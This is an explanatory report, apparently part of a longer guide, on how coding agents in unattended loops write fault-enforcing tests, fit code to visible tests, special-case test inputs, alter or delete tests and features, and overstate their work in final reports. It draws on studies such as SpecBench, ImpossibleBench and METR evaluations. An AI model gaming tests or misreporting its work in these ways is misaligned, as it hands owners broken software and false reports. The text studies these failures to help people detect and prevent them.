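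In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often models write tests of this kind. They took 145 pull requests from three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted 60,780 small faults in and around the changed code. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed and that a test written for the purpose could catch. They gave the old code and the faulty new code to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and had it write a test that covered the changed lines. The model had up to six turns to make the test pass, and it never saw the correct version of the new code.

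The tests fall into four kinds, depending on whether each one passes or fails on the faulty code and on the correct code. The examples below come from the shop, and the percentages come from the experiment.

| Kind of test | Faulty code | Correct code | Example | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | ten items cost 45 | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | ten items cost 50 | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
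| Weak | passes | passes | twelve items cost 54 | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | ten items cost 40 | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that treated the planted fault as correct behaviour were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call with default values crashed. The model wrote a test asserting that this call should raise an error.

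The rule for accepting tests explains part of this result. A test that has to pass on faulty code can only be weak or fault-enforcing. The table includes fault-revealing tests because the researchers kept tests that still failed after six turns, which existing test generators would discard or repair. An agent that edits its new tests until they pass is also accepting only passing tests. It will keep a fault-revealing test only if it treats the failure as possible evidence that the code is wrong.

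The percentages apply only to code with a fault that the existing suite had missed, so they don't mean that 8 to 17% of all the tests agents write protect a fault. The faults were also artificial, and the model was small. A stronger model might recognise more of the faults.

Two further studies suggest that the problem isn't confined to this setting. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that tests which models wrote after faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, against 25% for tests they wrote independently of it. Writing the tests first therefore helps, but most faults still go undetected. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that corrected test suites detected at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even with an explicit specification and inputs chosen to trigger the faults.

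Fault-enforcing tests tend to stay in the suite once they are added. Charoosaei and colleagues followed theirs through up to 49 later pull requests. By the end, 83 to 91% still passed with the fault present, and nearly all the rest were dropped from the study because somebody had rewritten the relevant code. The projects' own tests caught the fault at some point in 36% of SciPy cases, but in only 8% of pandas cases and 6% of Qiskit cases.

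In an unattended run, a test that expects the wrong result causes trouble when a later session tries to correct the code. Suppose that session rereads the shop's rule and changes `>` to `>=`. The test for ten items now fails because it expects 50 and gets 45. This looks exactly like a regression, so an agent that follows the loop's usual procedure edits the code until the test passes or reverts to the last commit. Either action restores the fault. The agent may then write in its notes that changing the discount broke the tests, which gives the next session a reason not to try the same fix.

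The agent can avoid this by checking where the 50 came from, which it can do if the shop's rule is still in a file it can read. If the rule was only in a conversation that the harness has since summarised, the test may be the only remaining record of what ten items should cost.

### Tests that never ran

`check_ten_items` contains the correct assertion and would expose the fault if it ran. But by default pytest collects only functions whose names begin with `test`, so it doesn't run this one and gives no warning. It also ignores files whose names don't follow its pattern.

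A test run can also appear to pass because some tests didn't run or because the exit code doesn't show that they failed. An agent may mark a test as skipped while it works on something else and leave it that way, or run only one folder of tests. It may also shorten a long report by piping it through a command that prints only the last few lines. The shell then normally returns that command's exit code, which is 0, instead of the 1 from the failed tests. The agent can still read the word "failed" if it is in those last lines, but a script that checks only the exit code treats the run as passing.

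Evidence on how often this happens is indirect. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) ran the test suites of Java projects before and after each pull request and checked that new and changed tests appeared in the expected runs. Among pull requests that changed only tests, they excluded 29.9% of those involving an agent and 16.2% of the others. Some of these exclusions came from errors in the tool that identified the tests, so neither percentage is a rate of tests that never ran.

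A test that never runs is the easiest of these failures to prevent. When the agent adds a test, the total in the runner's report should rise by one. If the agent runs the new test before writing the feature, as the previous section recommends, it can also detect the problem because the report won't show the expected failure.

### What merged pull requests show

The main comparison by Milanese and colleagues is much more favourable to agents. It covers 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 18,375 carried traces of a coding agent, such as its name in the list of co-authors. The researchers compared these with the other pull requests in the same project, holding the size of the change constant.

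In a typical project, 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests changed test code, against 45.8% of the others. The difference almost disappears when all projects are pooled (60.1% against 59.4%), because agents are more common in projects that test less.

Agent-supported pull requests also had about 1.5 times the odds of adding tests and between 0.51 and 0.77 times the odds of deleting them. Of the test methods they added, 6.4% had no assertion of their own, compared with 10.6% in the other group. The number of assertions per test was almost the same in both groups, and the researchers detected no difference in the use of mocks.

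Milanese and colleagues could measure coverage only where they managed to build the project and run its tests, which left 3,619 pull requests in 95 repositories. All of these changed test code. Where they also changed the program, the tests ran 51.3% of the new lines in agent-supported pull requests and 48.1% in the others. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points against agents to 9 points in their favour, so the researchers detected no difference but can't rule one out. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests covered less of the classes they exercised (44.5% against 55.6%), but only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups.

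The Java study by Milanese and colleagues looked for any assertion in complete, newly added tests and found none in 6.4% of those written by agents. Banik and colleagues looked for particular kinds of assertion in whatever lines a patch added, and rated 80.2% of agents' patches weak. These different measures help explain the gap between the figures. The agents in the Java study were also newer, since 40% of its agent-supported pull requests date from March and April 2026. That study is the better evidence on whether agents forget to assert anything at all, and it found that they do so less often than people.

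The disagreement over mocks is harder to settle. Hora and Robbes pooled commits from all their repositories, so the gap they found may partly reflect which projects use agents. But they also studied other languages, and the Java estimate is imprecise, compatible with agents' tests having anywhere from 0.61 to 1.19 times the odds of creating a mock.

These findings don't transfer directly to an unattended run, because a project had decided to merge every pull request in the study. The data therefore excludes any work that reviewers rejected for useless tests, and any assertion improved at a reviewer's request counts in the agent's favour. Developers also chose which tasks to hand over, and may have kept the awkward ones for themselves. Review may not have been thorough, since half the agent-supported pull requests were merged within about 36 minutes. But someone could reject the work before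 it was merged, whereas nobody can reject changes made in an overnight run until the run ends.

A merge is weak evidence that an agent's tests would catch a fault, and test coverage doesn't measure whether they would. *FeatureArc* (2026) judged agents' work by hidden tests. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% passed the hidden tests.

In the Java study, agent-supported pull requests modified existing tests less often, with odds ratios of about 0.7 to 0.76. This may not matter much when people do the rest of the maintenance, but it is some cause for concern in long unattended runs, where nobody else will update a stale test. Shang and colleagues found that agents look for tests to update mainly among those that fail, so they may miss stale tests that still pass.

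### When correct code fails a test

A test can also fail when the program is correct. Such false alarms can lead an agent to introduce a fault or disable a test it will need later.

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. A test of the shop's weekend sale that reads today's date from the computer is flaky because it passes on Friday and fails on Saturday. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2 to 16% of test failures in large software projects to flakiness.

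Agents may write more flaky tests than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used a program to search tests in open-source projects for patterns that often cause flakiness. The average rate of suspicious tests was 0.435 for agents and 0.301 for people. Agents' tests relied more often on random or otherwise unpredictable values, and on reading and writing files. These rates are based on the text of the tests, so a suspicious test may still work reliably.

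Even rare false alarms matter in a long run because the loop runs the suite so often. Suppose the shop's suite fails once in a hundred runs when nothing is broken. If the agent builds 200 features and runs the suite once for each, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The agent has always just edited something when a false alarm occurs, so it can easily blame an edit that didn't cause the failure.

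Rerunning a failed suite is a sensible first response. If false alarms are independent and occur in 1% of runs, two in a row would occur only once in 10,000 attempts. But rerunning also hides real faults that appear only some of the time. Suppose a shop's stock count goes wrong when two customers buy the last item at the same moment, and a test detects this in one run out of five. An agent that accepts the program if the suite passes in any of three runs will accept this fault 99.2% of the time.

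Google's repair agent, FlowAgent, skips tests that are already failing or known to be flaky instead of trying to fix them, according to *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026). This works because Google has a record of how its tests have behaved and developers who can look into the tests the agent skips. An agent building a new program overnight has no such record for a test it wrote an hour ago.

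An agent that can't explain a failure may disable the test or remove its assertion. Milanese and colleagues looked for modified tests that had lost all their explicit assertions. They found this in 0.79% of modified tests in agent-supported pull requests and 0.49% of those in other pull requests, with most cases in a few projects. Some of these losses may be harmless because the assertion moved into a helper function, and the researchers conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. The data also cover only changes that projects accepted.

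A test can also fail every time because the test itself is wrong. Shi and colleagues found that incorrect assertions caused 15.6% of the test failures in their experiment. In the table above, between 16 and 37% of the tests failed on both the faulty and the correct code, and only about one in twenty of those failures occurred because the test couldn't load.

Suppose somebody has corrected the price function, and an agent then writes a test, mistakenly believing the discount is 20%. The test expects 40 for ten items but gets 45, so it fails. The agent might change 0.9 to 0.8 in the function, which would undercharge everyone who places a large order. The twelve-item test would then fail, because it expects 54 and would get 48. Since the two tests contradict each other, the agent should check the shop's rule. But it could instead make both pass by adding a special price for orders of exactly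 ten.

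## Code written to satisfy visible tests

Giving orders of exactly ten a special price makes two contradictory tests pass, but it doesn't settle what the shop's discount is. The agent has fitted the program to the tests, so passing them is now much weaker evidence that the program works.

A few correct results are normally good evidence about untested cases. If a programmer writes a price function from the shop's rule and gets the right totals for 3, 10 and 12 items, the totals for 11 and 40 items are probably right too, because the same rule produces them all. That doesn't follow if the programmer wrote the function to produce those three totals. A function that returned 15, 45 and 54 for the tested orders and 0 for every other order would pass the same tests. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target.

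An unattended loop makes passing the target, because the agent keeps editing until the tests pass. The code can then satisfy the tests without satisfying the request in several ways:

- Features work alone but not together. The bulk discount and the gift cards each pass their own tests, but an order that uses both comes to the wrong total.
- The program special-cases known inputs. It recognises the orders in the tests and returns the expected totals for them.
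- The agent alters the tests, for instance by changing an expected total from 45 to 50.
- The behaviour is in the wrong place. The owner asks for a price function that the website and a phone app can share. The agent works out the discount inside the web page, where the tests run, and the phone app still charges 50.

Altering the tests violates premise 4, that nobody weakened the check during the run. The other three violate premise 3, because the check passes even though required behaviour is missing.

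### Features that work alone but not together

In *SpecBench* (May 2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of a program. They work at Weco AI, and three of the four also wrote the paper on AIDE, one of the outer loops they tested. Each of the benchmark's 30 tasks is to build a whole program. The smallest is a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest is an operating system kernel, with about 110,000.

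The agent receives a written specification, starter code and a suite of visible tests, most of which check one feature each. The researchers hide a second suite, which tests the same features in combination. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification requires the features to work together, and the reference program passes both suites.

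The result for each program is a gap:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

If a database passes every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, the gap between its two scores is 65 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments using Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with several models from Chinese developers. Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely.

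Gaps tended to be larger on larger programs. For every tenfold increase in code size, the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by 27 points according to the paper's main text (28 in the abstract). A typical run's gap may be much smaller. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

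Part of this increase may come from thinner testing. The average reference program grows from about 5,000 lines in the small tasks to 46,000 in the large ones, but the average number of visible tests hardly changes, from 53 to 54. Larger programs also have more ways to combine features, since 10 features make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Only eight tasks are over 25,000 lines, so a few difficult ones could have a large effect on the slope. The SQL database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth 9 points.

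Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. The visible scores barely distinguished the models, so an owner who switched to a cheaper model might see no change in the test report while the program got worse.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the outer loop matters less than the model. No loop was best for every agent. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with AIDE, Autoresearch and the Ralph loop. With Codex, AIDE produced the best held-out score and Autoresearch produced the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE produced the largest gap.

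Running the agents for more steps didn't reliably close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew later in the run, and the gap in the worst tenth of runs often grew too. Autoresearch's typical gap stayed flatter.

Apparent reward hacking also increased with more steps in an earlier experiment, which Zhao and colleagues include in an appendix. The researchers asked three older models to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster alone but did not speed up the training of a complete model. The share of results counted this way rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The label is doubtful, however, because a genuine improvement to a kernel that takes up little of the training time may not measurably speed up training.

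Self-review is an unreliable remedy. When the model reviewed its own history for signs of exploitation after each apparent improvement, the rate on the kernel tasks fell from 78.5% to 59.1%, but the rate on a second set of tasks, in algorithm design, rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### The compiler that memorised its tests

The most extreme result in SpecBench came from the task of writing a C compiler. Codex wrote a 2,900-line program that looked up each visible test program in a table of correct outputs instead of compiling it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

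Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE discarded it for the table, which scored higher on the visible tests. Autoresearch would have made the same choice, and so would an owner who saw only the visible test results.

Such deliberate exploits were rare among the programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected by hand. A more common failure was what they call feature isolation, which occurred in the database with the 65-point gap. The database had separate code for each kind of query but no shared record of which columns existed after joining two tables. Grouping and joining each worked, but the program could not group by a column that came from a join.

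A gap can also come from a requirement that no visible test covers. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, by their account under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It passed over 97% of the tests that used valid programs combining several features. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that gives three values to a function that takes two.

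Of the 299 held-out tests for this task, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid code, so the held-out suite does more than combine features that the visible tests cover. Another 150 come from a public suite that the developers had used while building the compiler, which probably makes its held-out score too favourable.

### A library that nothing used

A program can pass combined tests and still not be what the owner asked for. In June 2026, three Microsoft researchers gave GitHub's agent Copilot CLI a working data table for web pages (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, *Building to the Test*). They asked it to rebuild the table in a different web framework as a reusable library, which is code that other programs can call. Their 222 tests checked in a browser whether the new table behaved like the original. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests had to run on a demo application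 that contained the table.

The study had three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see their names and results, and its instructions described them as an aid, not the goal. The third omitted this caution and some other guidance. The researchers ran each condition three times with Claude Opus 4.7 and three times with GPT-5.5, for a total of 18 runs.

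They then checked whether the demo used the library for selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and navigating by keyboard. They counted a function as disconnected if the library lacked it or if the demo used its own copy instead. The table lists the results of the three runs in order.

| Condition | Claude: tests passed | Claude: disconnected functions | GPT: tests passed | GPT: disconnected functions |
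|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests, with the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests, without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

In the run that scored 161, GPT-5.5 had access to the tests but never ran them. Every other run with access to the tests scored at least 221, whether or not anything used the library.

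To confirm the audit, the researchers disabled parts of the delivered libraries and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, they disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resize tests still passed because the demo had its own resizing code. When they disabled the library's resizing code in a Claude run with the same overall score, 12 of the 29 tests failed because that demo used the library. They repeated the check for all 12 functions where the library's version was unused, and no test result changed. Disabling each of three functions that the demos did use caused tests to fail.

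A developer who installed one of the disconnected libraries would be relying on code that the tests had never run. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent produced a single 1,758-line file instead of an installable library. In its final report, the agent still listed sorting, selection and resizing as built, and it reported 222 passing tests, while the researchers' own scoring counted 221.

Access to the tests also changed how the agents worked. With access, Claude ran the suite 35 to 114 times and took 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without it. Each of Claude's runs without access included 10 or 11 files of unit tests it had written, but none of the 12 runs with access, by either model, included any. An owner who supplies a suite may therefore get fewer tests in total than one who doesn't.

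Three runs per cell are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the study covers only one component and one agent product. Claude kept the library in full use in four of its six runs with access to the tests, whereas GPT-5.5 did so only in the run where it ignored the tests. But Copilot gives each model its own settings and instructions, so this difference may not come from the models.

The zeros in the first row don't show that the agents without tests would have connected a demo of their own to the library. Those agents left no demo to score, so the researchers wrote one for each run and connected it.

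### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses tasks that no correct program can pass, which removes the doubt that sometimes remains in SpecBench and the Microsoft study about whether an agent could have done the job properly. It takes tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects, and changes their tests to contradict the specification.

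A one-off task changes a single expected value, so the shop's ten-item test would require a total of 46 instead of 45. A conflicting task keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory one, so ten items would have to cost both 45 and 46. Under the main instructions, the agent should stop and explain if the tests are wrong. An agent that follows them scores 0%, and any pass counts as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The models sometimes altered the tests or special-cased the tested input. They also wrote objects that compared equal to any string, and functions whose output for the same input depended on how many times the test had called them. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder altered the tests in more than 79% of their passes, while GPT-5 and o3 used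 more varied methods.

These SWE-bench rates are rough. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting tasks because the changes had broken the test files. Some didn't compile, and an agent may have a legitimate reason to edit a broken test file.

*ImpossibleBench* also tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
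| Strict instructions to stop if a test is wrong | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on conflicting SWE-bench tasks |
| A way to stop and ask for a person | On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12%; Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less |
| Read-only tests | Prevented passes by altering the tests, but not special-casing |
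| Hidden tests | Cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks |

Allowing an agent to stop is harder in an unattended run because nobody is there to answer. The harness has to accept "this test contradicts the specification" as a valid way to finish, or let the agent record the problem and move to another feature. A loop that sends the agent back until every test passes leaves it no honest way to finish such a task. In *ImpossibleBench*, repeated attempts slightly increased cheating on SWE-bench tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification, from 33% to 38% on average, and raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

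An owner can also look for contradictions before any coding starts. *SpecGuard* (2026) tested this on 349 SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol detected 57.0% of the one-off contradictions and wrongly flagged 6.0% of the original tasks. Claude Opus 5 detected 70.5% and wrongly flagged 3.4%. Such a check would remove many, but not all, of the impossible tests from an overnight run.

The *ImpossibleBench* rates describe models from 2025. Ghosh (2026) ran the LiveCodeBench tasks with newer models in *Truthgate*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Every pass came from special-casing. No model passed a conflicting task, and Sonnet passed 43% of the one-off tasks. *Truthgate* is a preprint by one author at a small company, and its runs on these tasks used only Anthropic's models.

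The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often Sonnet cheated. On 60 one-off tasks, it cheated 22 times under the ordinary prompt. Adding a sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the session reduced this to 8, and a sentence forbidding special-casing reduced it to 1. Sonnet still passed the original versions of the tasks at the same rate.

In 16 of 55 cases, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before it had run any tests, so repeated failures don't explain all of the cheating. Sonnet and Opus disclosed none of their 52 cases without being asked, but the agents disclosed the special case every time Ghosh asked them afterwards for a final report. Requiring a report on what the agent changed and why can therefore help an owner find special cases, although models may not always disclose them.

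Results on the harder SWE-bench tasks are not available for these newest models. Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

### How scoring changes a model's apparent ability

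Cheating also affects estimates of how long a task an agent can complete. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model obtained information about a hidden test suite. In another, it found hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

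METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The scoring rule alone changes the estimate more than twentyfold. Discarding the cheating attempts gives such a wide interval because no data remain on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement and notes that the prompt and task wording can affect how much a model cheats. A loop that checks only whether tests pass in effect counts cheating as success, which is the rule that produces the 270-hour estimate.

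Newer models seem to cheat less, at least on one benchmark. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) examined passing runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. They confirmed violations on 68% of the compared tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and on none for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The rate for Anthropic's models rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Many violations involved finding the reference solution in the project's Git history. The researchers warn that the runs used different settings, so the comparison is only descriptive.

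Detected cheating could fall because models cheat less or because they hide it better, and METR raised the second possibility when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The results for Fable 5.1 suggest that it cheats less. It passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those, as one would expect if Fable 5.1 had stopped cheating and failed instead. The results for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. Violations disappeared from 71 tasks, but the model passed only eight fewer, so it either solved most of the others properly or cheated in ways that the researchers missed. OpenAI also reports that, in its own test, the rate at which models exceeded their authorised scope on difficult or impossible tasks fell from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for Astra.

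### Is it reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap in SpecBench as reward hacking. Elsewhere in the paper, they define the term as optimising a stand-in measure while making the real objective worse. The memorising compiler fits this definition because it scored 97% on the visible tests, up from 53% for the real compiler, but zero on the held-out tests, down from 43%.

Most gaps between visible and held-out test scores don't show deliberate exploitation. If a database improves from 40% to 100% on the visible tests and from 20% to 60% on the held-out ones, its gap doubles from 20 to 40 points even though it has become much more useful. A compiler that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero because it fails both suites. Zhao and colleagues say that feature isolation is not deliberate reward hacking. The gap, their headline measure, therefore combines deliberate exploits with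 ordinary failures to build a working system.

Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, whereas more capable models generally cheated more on *ImpossibleBench*. If both benchmarks measured willingness to exploit tests, the trends would probably agree, so the difference supports an explanation based on ability. This evidence is only suggestive, because the benchmarks used different models and Ghosh found no simple relationship between strength and cheating.

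SpecBench also tests whether agents fail because they lack ability or because they lack information. It adds combined tests to the visible suite and keeps the original held-out suite for scoring. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do much more of the work once the tests showed what was missing. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it hardly changed, which suggests that the agents found the combinations difficult even when they could see what was required.

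The held-out tests may also be at fault. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used a panel of judges to look for tests that require more than the task description states. The panel flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. SpecBench has a reference program for every task, which shows that a program can pass the tests but not that someone could work out all the tests' requirements from the specification.

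Ma and colleagues reject the terms "cheating" and "reward hacking" for the disconnected libraries. A correct library would have passed every test, the agents couldn't read the test code, and nobody told them that passing was the goal. They call the behaviour "building to the test". It would still count as reward hacking under the broader definition of scoring well without doing the intended work, so this part of the dispute is about how to define the term.

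Ma and colleagues are less sure whether the agents knew they were writing code only to satisfy the tests. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests a deliberate choice. But agents also described complete libraries in their final reports when the code contained none, and the researchers think the agents may not have noticed the mismatch.

Reading a run's record often doesn't settle such questions. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the correct code, saw a test fail, and changed the code to prefer an outdated setting. It justified this as backward compatibility, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse. Luo and colleagues require evidence of a mechanism, intent and an effect on the score before they record a violation. Even so, when two of them sorted 39 runs into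 legitimate passes, violations and other unearned passes, they agreed on only 31. In *ProgramBench* (2026), nine model judges disagreed about cheating on 40 to 57% of tasks for the three stronger models. The section on independent checks covers detection further, including EvilGenie's comparison of methods.

Changing one condition and running the task again gives clearer evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Likely remedy |
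|---|---|---|
| The agent can't combine the features | It still fails after seeing tests of similar combinations | A stronger model or smaller tasks |
| The agent lacked information | After seeing some combined tests, it passes others that it hasn't seen | More combined tests |
| The agent chose to fit the tests | A sentence forbidding this stops it, without reducing honest passes | Clear instructions and an acceptable way to report failure |
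| The held-out tests are unfair | Competent programmers who have only the specification fail them too | Corrected tests |

By this standard, Sonnet's special-casing in Ghosh's experiment was largely a choice. A single sentence would not have given the model an ability it lacked, and no model, however capable, could have passed those tests honestly.

The evidence on the disconnected libraries is less complete. GPT-5.5 connected keyboard navigation to the library in four of the five runs where it built a demo, so it could evidently connect at least one function. It left most of the others disconnected despite a clear request for a reusable library. Researchers could test whether it was able to connect the rest by telling it in advance that somebody will disable each part of the library and expect the matching tests to fail. If it then connected everything, lack of ability could not explain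 the earlier runs.

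## Functionality removed and reported as cleanup or repair

An agent that can't get a feature to pass its tests can make the test suite pass by deleting both the feature and its tests. Suppose the shop's gift-message feature keeps failing three tests. After several attempts, the agent deletes the message box, the code that saves the message and the three tests, and commits the change as "Remove obsolete gift-message code". Every remaining test passes. The commit message accurately describes what the agent deleted, but the code wasn't obsolete, because the owner still wants gift messages.

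Premise 4 of the loop's reasoning is that nobody weakened the check or the list of required behaviour during the run. Here the agent deleted the only tests that could reveal the missing functionality, so the premise is false even though the test report is genuine.

### Telling removal apart from ordinary deletion

A change removes functionality if it takes away behaviour that the owner still requires. Deleting a faulty version of a required feature counts too, since the owner wanted it repaired. Three legitimate kinds of change can look much the same in a diff:

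| Change | Does the program behave differently? | Does the owner still want the old behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting dead code, which nothing uses | No | Makes no difference |
| Refactoring, which restructures code but keeps its behaviour | No | Yes, and still has it |
| Retiring a feature on request | Yes | No |
| Removing functionality | Yes | Yes |

An agent can investigate the first question by running the program and searching for code that uses the part, but a search can miss some uses. If a web page calls the gift-message function by a name stored in a settings file, the function may look unused to an agent that searches only the Python files. The second question is about what the owner wants, which may not be clear from the code. To answer it, the agent needs to consult the specification, the feature list or the owner.

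An agent can also remove only part of a feature. If it "simplifies" a shop's checkout code by deleting the line that rejects negative quantities, ordinary orders still work, and nobody notices the missing check until a customer enters a negative quantity.

### How deletion improves the score

Suppose the shop has 100 tests, and the only three that fail are for gift messages. If the agent deletes the gift message feature and its three tests, the pass rate rises from 97% to 100%, even though the agent has fixed nothing.

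A loop that rejects changes that break passing tests would accept this one, because the three deleted tests were already failing. If gift messages also had two passing tests and the agent deleted those too, 95 of 95 tests would pass, and a loop that checks the new report only for failures would still find none.

Coverage can rise in the same way. Suppose a program has 1,000 lines and the tests run 900 of them, but only 40 of the 100 lines that handle gift messages. If the agent deletes those 100 lines, the tests run 860 of the remaining 900, and coverage rises from 90% to almost 96%. An agent that has finished 199 of 200 features can also delete the unfinished one from the feature list, and a loop that runs until every feature is done will stop.

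The drop from 100 tests to 97 is the warning sign. Comparing test names at the start and end of a run is safer than comparing totals, because an agent could add three unrelated tests and bring the total back to 100. Neither comparison reveals the removal if the feature never had a test, in which case premise 3 has failed too.

In the merged Java pull requests discussed earlier, agents deleted tests less often than other contributors did, so this isn't typical of work that projects accept. It may be more common when an agent is told to make a problem go away and nobody reviews how it does so.

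### Deleting the file that contains the defect

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested what agents do under such an instruction, using 30 pull requests that each added a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Wynter planted defects in 25 of the pull requests and left five correct. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, for example by having the code that stores data depend on the code that serves web pages.

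Claude Code ran unsupervised on each pull request five times per model. Its instructions were to review the changes against the project's conventions, fix any problems the changes introduced and keep the edit small. Wynter counted a run as a repair only if the defect was gone and every program file the pull request had added still existed and contained code. If the defect was gone but one of those files was missing or empty, Wynter counted the feature as removed. Wynter also counted it as removed if the agent had undone a rename that was the purpose of the pull request.

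Two other settings used CodeAssure, a commercial checker that gave the agent the location of each violation and the aim of the repair. In both, the agent could make a second attempt if the checker still reported problems. In one, the checker also reported when a newly added file had disappeared. The table gives the results for the 125 runs in each setting.

| Setting | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
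|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 35 repaired, 13 removed | 59 repaired, 31 removed | 56 repaired, 44 removed |
| Checker, without the deletion check | 89 repaired, 19 removed | 92 repaired, 29 removed | 108 repaired, 17 removed |
| Checker, with the deletion check | 107 repaired, 7 removed | 118 repaired, 2 removed | 125 repaired, 0 removed |

Working alone, Claude Fable 5.1 got rid of the defect in 80% of runs but repaired it in only 45%. Fable ranks above Sonnet if the only measure is whether the defect was gone (80% against 72%), although Sonnet made slightly more repairs. Fable also deleted the feature in 5 of its 25 runs on pull requests that had no defect.

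According to Wynter, agents delete new code because that is the shortest way to satisfy the instruction literally. Most removals occurred when the defect was in a newly added file. Telling the agent exactly what was wrong didn't stop the removals. Without the deletion check, Sonnet removed the feature almost as often as it had when working alone, and Haiku did so more often.

The deletion check hardly changed how often the defect was gone, so its main effect was to replace removals with repairs. The improvement is statistically clear for Haiku and Sonnet, but for Fable it depends on a few pull requests. The check also made each run 13 to 42% more expensive, partly because more runs needed a second attempt.

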